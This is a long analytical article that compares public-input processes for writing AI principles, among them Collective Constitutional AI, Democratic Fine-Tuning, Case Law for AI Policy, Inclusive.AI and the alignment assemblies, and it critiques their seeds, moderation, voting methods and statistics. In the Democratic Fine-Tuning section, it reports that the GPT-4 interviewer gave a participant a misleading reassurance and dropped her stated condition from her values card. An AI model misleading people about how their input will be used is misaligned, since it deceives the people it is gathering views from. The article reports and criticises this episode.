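The organisation's figures are not always consistent either. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The index puts that figure at 37% and gives 58% as the share of people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, so the review may have used the figure for the wrong question.

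Both questions are about trust, and people could answer them consistently while changing their minds about what a chatbot should do. The rounds also can't show whether individuals changed their views, because the Collective Intelligence Project didn't plan to introduce panels, which question the same people repeatedly, until 2026. A panel could show whether the 38% who prefer AI's decisions are the same people each time.

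## How did the voting platform shape the principles people proposed to Anthropic?

The same people might have proposed different principles to Anthropic on a different website. CCAI's participants spent much of their time voting on statements written by others, and had usually read about 30 of them before they could write their own. Some of those statements came from the organisers, who also decided which proposals other participants would see.

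### What a participant saw

Huang and colleagues built a web app around a modified version of Polis and invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants read that a team of AI researchers wanted its AI to behave in line with the public's values and would use the resulting rules to train it. The app then showed them one statement at a time to vote on.

Participants couldn't reply to a statement or ask its author what it meant. They also saw no examples of a chatbot following or breaking a rule, which made some rules hard to judge. For example, a chatbot that strictly obeyed the sensible-sounding rule "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" might refuse to guess why someone's car won't start. Huang and colleagues later suggested showing participants examples of model behaviour, so that they could connect an abstract principle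 with its results.

On standard Polis, people can add a statement without voting first. Huang and colleagues thought that requiring 30 votes first helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. The requirement also meant that hardly any proposals were first reactions to the question. A participant who had come to ask for more privacy, for example, might have decided that someone had already covered her idea.

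Polis also limits statements to fewer than 140 characters, according to *Polis*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the platform. CCAI probably kept that limit, since one submission from the pilots breaks off mid-sentence after 138 characters. Such a short limit favours rules without exceptions. For example, the principle against medical advice in Anthropic's own constitution includes an exception for general questions about biology and medicine, and is too long for Polis.

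On Polis, a participant can click "Agree" 30 times in a row without having to choose between statements. Huang and colleagues nearly used another platform, All Our Ideas, but abandoned their prototype at the last minute. On All Our Ideas, people see two statements and choose the one they prefer. In their paper *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) consider it ideal for people who broadly agree with the options but have different priorities, which fairly describes CCAI's participants. Anthropic might have learned more from it about which principles mattered most to them.

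### Votes and statements

Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. The error matters little because both figures are only slightly above the required 30 votes, so most people probably did little more than the minimum. A typical participant voted on about 14% of the 275 statements left after moderation.

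The number of submitted statements, 1,127, is more unusual. Across its conversations, the Computational Democracy Project has seen roughly ten people vote for every one who writes a statement. At that rate, only about 100 of CCAI's participants would have written anything, averaging about 11 statements each. Far more people probably wrote statements. Participants had come through a survey company and been asked to contribute principles, so many may have treated writing one as part of the job. Some of them presumably had nothing to propose, which would help explain why so few statements passed moderation.

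Polis chooses the next statement for each participant at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues give each one this weight:

weight = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated chances that a participant will agree or pass. N is the number of votes so far, and E is larger for statements that help separate the opinion groups. When a statement has no votes yet, Polis sets both chances at one half. If we leave E aside, the weight of a new statement is (½ × ½ × 9)², or about 5. An established statement with 80% agreement and 10% passes has a weight of about 0.5, so Polis is about ten times as likely to show the new one. Most of this advantage disappears within 30 votes.

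After that, popularity counts for more. A statement with 90% agreement and 5% passes is about five times as likely to appear as one with 45% agreement and 15% passes, again ignoring E. Huang and colleagues don't describe any change to this part of Polis. If they made none, people wrote their proposals after reading a selection that favoured new statements and ones that others already liked. E counters this by showing divisive statements more often, but people would still have seen plenty of popular ones.

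### Twenty-one examples from the organisers

In the pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. Huang and colleagues found that people wrote more useful statements when they were given clear examples. The seeds therefore changed what participants wrote, which was partly why the organisers included them.

The organisers based seven of the 21 seeds on Anthropic's own constitution and wrote the other 14 to cover a wider range of views. They tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, including one that would have the AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that would have it protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive. Huang and colleagues admitted that choosing the seeds was "an inherently subjective exercise".

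They nevertheless thought the seed statements were unlikely to have made a material difference to the final list, because participants had added many statements of their own and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

The first voters had to vote on all 21 seed statements before writing anything, because there were fewer than 30 statements to vote on. This would have continued until moderators had accepted about ten new statements. Over the whole process, moderators accepted roughly one statement for every four participants. At that rate, about 40 people would have read every seed before writing their proposals. The number could have been much higher if many people arrived at once and the moderators fell behind.

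Later participants could also see the seeds. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* explains that Polis might show any accepted statement to any participant at any time. If Polis had chosen evenly from all 275 statements, including the seeds, late in the process, someone who voted on 30 would have seen two or three seeds on average. More than nine in ten such people would have seen at least one.

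The argument also leaves out indirect influence. An early participant who had just read 21 seeds might imitate them, and a later one might then imitate that participant without seeing any seeds. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), published four months before Anthropic announced CCAI, describes seeds as helping to set a conversation's tone and warns that seeding and moderation can silence voices or bias the results. Two of its Anthropic co-authors, Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, later worked on CCAI.

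### Which seeds reached the final list

Nine of the seed statements reappear nearly word for word in the finished Public constitution, although some are combined with similar statements in a single principle. The appendices to Huang and colleagues' paper contain both the seed statements and the constitution.

| Kind of seed | Number | Reappear nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Anthropic's constitution, not tagged controversial | 5 | 5 |
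| Based on Anthropic's constitution, tagged controversial | 2 | 0 |
| New, not tagged controversial | 8 | 4 |
| New, tagged controversial | 6 | 0 |

Nine of the 21 seed statements (43%) passed the cut-off for agreement across the opinion groups. That is no higher than the rate for statements in general, slightly under half of which passed because the cut-off was just above the median score. Among the 13 seeds that weren't tagged controversial, nine passed, but a fair comparison would also have to leave out the participants' own controversial statements.

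Some of the nine ideas would probably have made the list without the organisers' help. Participants wrote something close to at least five of them, such as "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can". For that idea, the researchers kept the seed's wording, which asks the AI to be as helpful to the user as possible. Seeds were also on the platform before participants' statements, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, which Huang and colleagues cite as a basis for their criteria, advises moderators to reject a statement that repeats one they have already accepted. If a participant independently wrote that the AI shouldn't say racist things, moderators could have rejected the statement because a seed already made that point.

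The claim that the seeds made no material difference seems roughly right for their direct effect on the list. They supplied the wording for at most nine of the 75 principles, and perhaps four of those nine ideas would have been missing without them. Of the controversial seeds, only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories resembles anything in the Public constitution, and only loosely.

The effect matters more when someone uses the Public constitution as evidence of what the public and Anthropic independently agree on. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes both the public's principles and Anthropic's, and "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears in both lists. The wording is identical because the organisers had turned Anthropic's principle into a seed statement. Huang and colleagues gave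 two examples of public principles similar to Anthropic's when they announced CCAI. One of them, on freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, had also started as a seed based on Anthropic's constitution.

"Collective Constitutional AI" describes the public's principles as largely self-generated, except for one inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But the principles on human rights and on torture, slavery and cruelty came from seed statements, and Anthropic had based its own versions on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Participants endorsed these statements, but that doesn't show they would have thought of them.

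The organisers also wrote both of the "conflicting public statements" that Huang and colleagues give as examples, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty. Neither won over both opinion groups. Participants disagreed about them, but we can't tell whether they would have raised the subject themselves.

Divisive seeds may also have affected the final list by shaping the opinion groups. Statements that divide people and collect many votes tend to count most when Polis sorts participants into these groups. If the seeds on liberty and the common good helped determine who belonged to which group, they also helped determine which other statements counted as having support in both. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the published lists, but researchers could test for it by removing the seeds from the released votes, recalculating the groups and checking whether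 the same statements pass.

### Setting the tone

We can't tell from the number of seeds that survived whether the seeds influenced the other 66 principles. All 21 seeds begin with "The AI should" or "The AI shouldn't", and most of the participants' statements that Huang and colleagues reproduce have much the same form. This could be because people copied the seeds, because the organisers had asked for rules, or because moderators tidied up the wording.

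The seed statements may also have suggested subjects. One said that the AI should be careful about balancing both sides of controversial political issues. Its original wording doesn't appear in the Public constitution, but participants wrote several statements of their own about presenting all sides, and those were included. Participants may already have cared about political balance, as many Americans do, or some may have just voted on the seed and wanted to word it better.

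The organisers could have tested whether the seed statements led people to ask for balance by running two separate conversations of about 500 people each, with different seeds. If both groups had asked for balance, the seeds would be an unlikely explanation. A test may still be possible, because Polis chose partly at random which seeds each person saw. If the released data link each statement to its author's earlier votes, researchers could compare the proposals of people who had seen the seed on political balance with those of people who hadn't.

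Seeds help readers interpret a rule's absence from the final list. Without them, a rule might be missing only because nobody thought of it. The organisers used seeds to ask participants whether the AI should avoid acting as if it gave official professional advice, and whether it should avoid acting as if it had a human identity. Neither seed made the list, so we can be fairly confident that those two rules had less support than the others, at least as the organisers worded them.

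### What the moderators removed

The Collective Intelligence Project did all the moderation itself, using criteria set in advance. According to Huang and colleagues, it removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded, technically infeasible or about what the product could do. It removed about three quarters of the 1,127 statements. Huang and colleagues don't report how many were removed for each reason, so readers can't tell whether moderation mostly removed duplicates or discarded much of what the public had asked for.

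Moderators rewrote statements where they could instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." The new version is clearer but narrower. It arguably doesn't cover a chatbot that helps a user write harassing messages to a colleague, which the original would. The moderators made such changes before the vote, though, so the votes apply to the wording that participants read.

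Huang and colleagues also removed statements they thought training couldn't satisfy, and these removals were more consequential. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. They rejected a demand that it keep up with current events because that would take more than a change to its constitution. Another statement they rejected would have barred people with criminal records from using AI and had developers set it up to limit illegal uses.

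These decisions were sensible if the only aim was to produce principles for Constitutional AI. A grader model that compares two written responses can't control who gets an account or connect a chatbot to the news. But Anthropic can do both, so the demands were infeasible only for this training method. The moderators had narrowed the question of what the public wants from an AI to what that method could deliver.

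They also didn't draw the line very consistently. Participants could vote on whether AI should be an ordained minister, which few wanted, but not on whether it should report crimes. Three statements about people with disabilities passed moderation, although accessibility depends heavily on the product's design. One of the organisers' own seed statements would have the AI rectify historical injustices and systemic biases "in its decision-making algorithms". A chatbot can't rewrite its algorithms by choosing a better response, so the organisers might well have rejected this statement as infeasible if a participant had proposed it.

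The Computational Democracy Project notes that people on Polis get no feedback about whether moderators accepted their statement, so a participant whose statement was rejected might never have found out. Someone who wanted the AI to report crimes therefore had no reason to try again with something a model could do, such as urging a user to contact the police. If moderators had briefly explained their decisions, participants might have turned some of the rejected demands into usable principles.

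As a result, the public's agenda lost most questions about who may use an AI, what its developer should do about misuse and where it gets its information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that CCAI didn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from them. Some participants tried to raise such matters anyway, but the others couldn't vote on them, so nobody knows how many of the 1,002 participants wanted, for example, a chatbot that reports crimes. Ten extra statements with an average number of votes would have used about 1,400 votes, or less than 4% of the total. The researchers could then have left the popular ones out of training and passed them on to Anthropic's product teams.

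## Do people answer differently when asked about cases, values or priorities instead of rules?

People probably do answer differently, but none of the 2023 projects showed it, because none asked the same people the same question in different forms. In CCAI, Huang and colleagues asked for rules. Among OpenAI's grant teams, Democratic Fine-Tuning looked for the values behind people's opinions, Case Law for AI Policy asked which details of a situation matter, and Inclusive.AI gave people a limited number of votes to divide up. A fourth team, Energize.AI, stayed closer to CCAI by collecting guidelines.

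Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that voting on rules can hide differences in what people value. One person who values honesty pays attention to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another watches for ways her words could mislead, and a third cares most about being true to himself. All three could click "Agree" on a statement that the AI should be honest and still want different things from a chatbot.

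### From an opinion on abortion to a value

Klingefjord and colleagues developed Democratic Fine-Tuning to tell such people apart. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it's open and that it's intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

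The 500 participants were Americans who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. In another, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

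Participants wrote what they thought ChatGPT should consider in its response, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 then questioned them about it. It could ask about similar choices they had made, people they admired, or what a rule was meant to protect. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and the process typically took 15 minutes.

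The paper includes one full conversation. A language model had rated this participant's first answer on abortion as the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion, because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she eventually said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself at the time, but had since stopped being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she paid attention to now, she mentioned other people's feelings, how scared she had been, the consequences she hadn't fully considered and, later, the Bible.

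The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was only meant to guide ChatGPT's conversations with her. She objected again, then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot treated her value as submitted.

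Klingefjord and colleagues consider this a success because the chatbot got past a slogan to something more personal. The conversation did reveal far more about her than a vote would have. But the card left out the one condition she insisted on, and the chatbot's reassurance was misleading. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, the goal was a single model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The card also left out her opposition to abortion, so a model that followed it could support a Christian user's decision to have an abortion if the user's church permits it.

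Some participants didn't get a card of their own. If a language model judged that an existing card expressed the same value, the software showed them that card instead. When the team asked later, 95% of participants felt that the shared card represented them well.

### Which value is wiser

The team also wanted to know how the values related to one another. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, such as a parent who used to focus on discipline and now focuses on sparking the child's curiosity. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most of a story's readers agreed, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applied only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

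Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A. PageRank lets the first participant's vote count indirectly towards D, even if that participant never saw D.

How votes are counted can change which values rank highest. On the abortion question, women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, the value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the process can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. That would be an advantage, but the evidence is one value from about 13 conversations.

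The winning value about religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. So the participant who had called abortion murder contributed to a part of the graph whose winning value would leave the girl considerable freedom to decide. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report what the participant thought of that value.

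The votes on wisdom may also depend on how persuasive the stories were, since the team's instructions led GPT-4 to present each change as a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally convincing story about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline, and showing it to a separate group. If most of that group also thought the parent had become wiser, the original arrow would mean very little. Each arrow also had few votes, about 15 on average, with 500 people reading three stories each.

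Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values depend heavily on context, and partly for this reason they prefer a graph to a short constitution. Their results give this mixed support. They showed participants values from the question they had chosen and from the two other questions, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the values from their own question and 38.3% of the others. The team concluded that the values generalise well, but the result also suggests that values depend less on context than the team argues. But the software had selected values similar to the participant's own, which may have hidden some of the difference.

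### Did Republicans and Democrats agree?

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. People whose first answers were ideological felt no less well represented than the others. About 75% gained respect for the other participants.

The researchers also showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of these participants, 89% thought the position was fair. An appendix gives the same figure as the share of people who put the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think the position is fair and still prefer their own value.

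The Meaning Alignment Institute reported that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use, despite their different views on abortion. To check this, the team searched the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values but had both judged the same third value wiser than their own, and found many. But in a sample of 500, a search like this could find many such pairs even if the two parties mostly disagreed. It would be more informative to know, for each pair of values compared, what share of each party judged one wiser than the other.

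The low level of disagreement overall is better evidence. The team discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, and this happened to only two of the 71 arrows with enough votes to consider. (The later paper reports 100 arrows, so the team apparently changed how it counted them.) If the parties had been sharply divided on many of the stories, the team would probably have discarded more.

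The agreement may well be real, but it is on an easier question than abortion. The Institute says people agree more when asked what a model should take into account than when asked how it should respond. A Republican and a Democrat may both want ChatGPT to help the girl find a wise mentor, while hoping the mentor gives her opposite advice.

*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a commentary on OpenAI's grant program, criticises the program for assuming that participation is about extracting values and that those values need consensus. Democratic Fine-Tuning fits that description better than most of the projects. When its team couldn't resolve a conflict between two values, they left the conflict out of the graph, though this happened only about 4% of the time.

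Klingefjord and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled comparison of formats. They held two Polis conversations, each with 300 similarly recruited Americans. One repeated CCAI's request for chatbot rules, and the other used the abortion question. The second conversation therefore had the same subject as Democratic Fine-Tuning and similar participants, and differed mainly in the process.

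Democratic Fine-Tuning got better ratings than Polis on every relevant survey question, but the researchers compared how people felt about the two processes, not what they answered. Many people would probably rather spend 15 minutes talking about themselves to an attentive chatbot than vote on a series of statements, even if both led to the same result.

The reports from both Polis conversations are public, so someone could still compare the winning statements on abortion with the winning values. But some of the difference would also come from the statements used to seed the Polis conversation. The organisers used 25 first answers from the chatbot interviews, and the chatbot was designed to look for the values behind such answers.

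### Which details matter in a case

The Case Law team wanted people to be able to answer "it depends". In August 2023, Feng and colleagues held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the US and UK. They had collected 33 questions that people might put to an AI, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. The experts considered five ways an AI could respond:

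- warn that the question violates the content policy
- refuse, and recommend a professional
- give general advice without citing facts
- give a specific answer that cites facts, such as the relevant laws
- ask a follow-up question

A response counted as appropriate if the expert would have no concerns about the asker reading it. The experts then explained which details affected their judgement. For the mobile game company that sells user data, they wanted to know where it operates, what data it collects, whether advertisers also collect data, whether any players are children and how the terms of service are worded.

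These answers contain information that a vote on a rule would leave out. A lawyer might be happy for an AI to explain privacy law to the owner of a poker app, but want it to ask about the players' ages before advising the owner of a cartoon racing game. She couldn't express that by voting on the Polis statement "The AI should not give legal advice", and a more precise statement of her own might not fit within the character limit.

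Next, GPT-4 writes new versions of a case by varying one detail. In the game company case, the advertisers collect no data in one version, collect it for themselves in another, and also share it with the company in another. Members of the public then rate how appropriate each of the five responses is, and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. If a response gets much lower ratings when the advertisers share data, the public presumably thinks that detail matters too.

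Feng and colleagues propose this process and illustrate it with examples, so the experts' lists are best treated as predictions of what would change people's judgements. The public's ratings of the example cases would also be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 changed more than the advertisers. The owner's company is "popular" in one version, "successful" in another and "prominent" in a third, and each version ends with a differently worded question. Changing only the sentence about advertisers would be safer.

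The idea that people agree more easily on cases than on principles therefore remains mostly a theory. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* connects it to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on reasoning by analogy, but the paper's author has since begun collaborating with the Case Law team and so isn't a neutral judge of the team's method.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that the Case Law process requires deciding in advance who counts as an expert. This seems reasonable for privacy law, since a licensed lawyer is likely to know which details matter. It would be much harder to decide who is an expert on how to answer the girl considering an abortion.

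### Votes as a budget

Inclusive.AI asked about priorities. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) recruited 114 US internet users and showed them GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other. Afterwards, they had 48 hours to vote by dividing tokens between several options for how future models should interpret political videos, so unlike Polis users, they couldn't fully support every option.

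The researchers compared two ways of counting the tokens. In weighted voting, each token is worth one vote. In quadratic voting, the votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens placed on it, so four tokens are worth two votes. People can still show that they care a lot about one option, but each extra vote takes more tokens than the last.

They also compared giving every participant the same number of tokens with giving 20% of participants 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of a technology's early adopters. Combining the two counting methods with the two distributions gave four conditions.

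The counting method can change the result when people have unequal numbers of tokens. Suppose five people with 16 tokens each want the model to describe the speakers' emotions, and 20 people with one token each want it to stick to the facts. The five win by 80 votes to 20 in weighted voting, but quadratic voting gives each of them only four votes, so the result is a 20–20 tie. If everyone had the same number of tokens and put them all on one option, the 20 would win under either method.

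Sharma and colleagues describe how voting methods affected participants' views of how democratic the process was, not which options won, although they write that the methods "significantly influence outcomes". Participants rated the process on a scale from V-Dem, a research project that measures how democratic countries are. Quadratic voting strengthened their sense of liberal democracy and political equality. When everyone had the same number of tokens, participants also considered quadratic voting less likely than weighted voting to produce unexpected results. OpenAI's review similarly reports only that people perceived some methods as more democratic and fair.

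Even if different options had won, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the voting method. Split evenly, 114 people make four groups of about 28, and groups that small could easily differ in their preferences by chance. The researchers could count one group's votes both ways to see whether the winner changes, although people may divide their tokens differently when they know that concentrated tokens count for less.

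The study did find a difference in the answers themselves between the public and ten journalists whom the researchers had interviewed about political videos. The journalists emphasised emotion and narrative, while the public cared more about factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality. The journalists' profession could explain this, but the format may have contributed, since they answered in interviews and the public answered on a voting platform.

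### Comparing the projects

Energize.AI's platform, Aligned, is the most similar to CCAI because its participants propose and rate guidelines. *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) reports that initial tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. The three policies by Konya and colleagues got at most 81%. However, Aligned is designed to find widely supported guidelines, so its final list should be popular. The 93% figure also doesn't show whether people changed their ratings between rounds or better guidelines replaced weaker ones.

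| Project | What people provided | Participants | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Values, and judgements of which is wiser | 500 Americans | Abortion, parenting or the January 6 riot | 89% felt well represented |
| Case Law for AI Policy | Details that affect which response is appropriate | 20 legal experts | Legal advice | Lists of relevant details |
| Inclusive.AI | Tokens divided between options | 114 Americans | Interpreting a presidential debate | Quadratic voting seemed more democratic |
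| Aligned | Guidelines and ratings of them | 680 people | AI behaviour in general | 30 guidelines with 93% support |

The 93% in the table measures support for a document, while the 89% measures how well people felt represented, so the figures don't show that guidelines are more popular than values. The subjects also differ, and people would probably find it harder to agree about abortion than about general guidelines, whatever the format.

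### The same people asked in two ways

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later study by OpenAI researchers, came closer to a proper comparison because the same people judged both actual responses and written criteria for the same prompts. It used answers from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, whose input OpenAI had already drawn on in 2025 to update its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four possible chatbot responses. They then rated six criteria for a good response, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

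The criteria applied to one prompt at a time, so they were much narrower than CCAI's principles. When a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted arguments on both sides and rejected a clear, one-sided stance. When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants favoured a clear moral objection. Comparing the two shows how a general rule might fail, because a rule to present all sides fits the first prompt well but not the second.

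The hiring prompt also divided opinion, since another criterion with a positive rating asked for a neutral, non-judgmental tone. It's hard to know how many people held each view. Participants didn't see criteria that others had added, so a positive rating sometimes reflects one person's opinion.

Hitzig and colleagues scored each response to test how well the criteria matched people's rankings. For every criterion a response met, they added that criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counted twice as much as one with the same average and only one rater. They then checked whether participants had also ranked the higher-scoring response higher overall.

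People's rankings matched their ratings in 61% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This seems a weak match, given that the same people supplied both. But they may not have contradicted themselves in the other 39%, because they may have left out a criterion that mattered to them, or the scoring may have given too much weight to a minor one. Averages could also hide individuals whose rankings and ratings matched perfectly.

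The match was better in a follow-up in which 982 people ranked three responses to each of 140 prompts. The scores agreed with the group's overall ranking in about 75% of pairs, and with an individual's choice in a little over 60%. Individual agreement was similar among returning participants and new ones, who had never seen the criteria, so the criteria didn't just reflect the tastes of the people who wrote them. Hitzig and colleagues caution against directly comparing the first study's 61% with the follow-up's 75%, because the two studies used different kinds of responses.

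Participants in the original study always ranked the responses before rating the criteria. Those in CCAI saw no responses, and might have voted differently on the rule to present all sides if they had just read a balanced reply to the manager. To test this, researchers could randomly assign half of a sample to vote on general rules and then rank responses, and the other half to do the same tasks in reverse order. They could then see whether the order changed the votes, and whether people who supported a rule also preferred the responses that followed it.

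There is also some evidence that it helps to ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares a constitution derived from people's choices between responses with one that also drew on their reasons and values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the second constitution. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the second put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

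## What did people say in the alignment assemblies, and how did the agenda change?

Some of the alignment assemblies let participants change what the group was discussing. This matters because people tend to stick to the choices a survey gives them. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment on what people value in a job. Given five possible answers, virtually everyone picked one of them. When the question was open-ended, nearly 60% gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

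A group's agenda can change in this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people already worry about relying too much on AI, but no statement mentions it. Once one of them adds a statement about it, the others can vote for it, and the results show a new priority.

### Choosing between risks

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in keeping the public safe from AI. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants answered by completing a prompt that ended in "I want to make sure...". According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI took part as a "committed audience". It agreed to join a roundtable, consider the results and respond to them, but did not commit to acting on them.

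Participants chose between pairs of statements on All Our Ideas, the platform that Huang and colleagues nearly used for CCAI, and could add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they couldn't act on. The last group included a statement that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all, so participants could vote for stricter rules on AI but not for abandoning it.

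These were the five highest and five lowest statements, in shortened form:

| "I want to make sure..." | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI models; overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There are enough regulations to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact-checking, hate speech, planned violence and harmful questions | 64 |
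| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| AI isn't used for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get overly attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what the user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Developers get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" | 20 |

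Participants had written all of the top five. The Citizens Foundation, which operates the platform, concludes in *AI Risk Prioritization* that the public expanded the experts' agenda.

The organisers wanted to know which risks developers should design evaluations (tests) for, and wrote their seed statements accordingly. But the statements with the highest average scores were about oversight, public understanding and governance. Only one of the final report's six recommendations was to create new evaluations. The others included monitoring models after release, showing that usage policies are enforced and sharing data on how people use the models.

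Governance was partly the organisers' idea, since some of their seed statements already covered who should measure risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project also concluded that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI. That conclusion seems too strong, because "let it run wild" is an extreme way to argue for fewer rules, and a milder statement might have scored much better. The comparison with nuclear weapons had the third-lowest score, so participants apparently didn't favour the most heavy-handed regulation either.

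A low score means that people usually preferred the alternative, not that they disagreed with the statement. Most participants may well think it's bad for people to fall in love with chatbots but consider planned violence more urgent. The statement about repeating what the user will agree with is harder to interpret, because the organisers probably meant to write "does not just repeat". If participants saw the wording in the report, they may have rejected it because they wanted the opposite.

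### From pairs to a ranking

Salganik and Levy developed a method for turning such choices into a ranking. They first estimate how much each respondent *j* values each statement *i*, which they call θ. They then calculate the statement's score:

score of *i* = 100 × average of Φ(θ*ji* − θ*jk*) over all respondents *j* and all other statements *k*

The function Φ turns the difference between the values a respondent gives two statements into the probability that she will choose the first. If she values both equally, the probability is 50%. If there were only three statements and one respondent, who valued them at 1, 0.5 and −0.5, she would choose the first over the second 69% of the time and over the third 93% of the time. The first statement's score would be the average of these, 81.

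The Collective Intelligence Project gives a simpler description of its priority score, saying it is based on the ratio of wins to losses. A score of 67 probably means a statement won about two thirds of its comparisons.

Statements that participants add late have fewer comparisons because earlier voters couldn't have seen them. Salganik and Levy use those voters' other choices, along with other people's choices, to estimate what they would have thought of the late statements, but the estimates depend on the assumptions of their statistical model. A simple count of wins and losses includes no such estimate.

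The Collective Intelligence Project did not publish how many comparisons each statement appeared in, but an earlier survey allows a rough estimate. When the New York City Mayor's Office used All Our Ideas to collect proposals for a greener city, respondents made about 22 choices each. At that rate, an average statement in the AI survey would have appeared in about 320 comparisons over the two weeks. A statement that a participant added on the last day would have appeared in only about 23, unless the platform showed new statements more often.

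A statement of average popularity would score 65 or more about one time in ten if it had 23 comparisons, but almost never if it had 320. Some of the participants' statements could therefore have reached the top by luck.

Luck probably doesn't fully explain this, though. If both sets of statements had been equally popular and had received the same number of votes, there would have been about a 1 in 330 chance that participants wrote all of the top five. Participants probably did write some of the most popular statements, but the exact order is much less certain. Knowing the number of comparisons behind each score would help.

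Long statements may also have had an advantage. The third-place statement covers fact-checking and protection against hate speech, violence and harmful questions, so a voter could choose it for any of these reasons.

### Six participants meet OpenAI

After the survey, six participants joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The organisers contacted the first few people who had said they were interested, spoke to each for 15 to 30 minutes, and chose those who seemed serious and available. According to a statement in the archive of PDIS, a digital innovation team in Taiwan's government, the survey's 1,000 participants set the agenda for this discussion. That is partly true, but the organisers also used the meeting to get feedback on their own recommendations.

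The discussion made overreliance on AI a larger part of the agenda. One woman compared ChatGPT with GPS, which has made people worse at finding their own way, and worried that AI would similarly weaken independent thinking. She saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant feared that governments would rely on AI for decisions until people lost control over their lives, even if the decisions were better.

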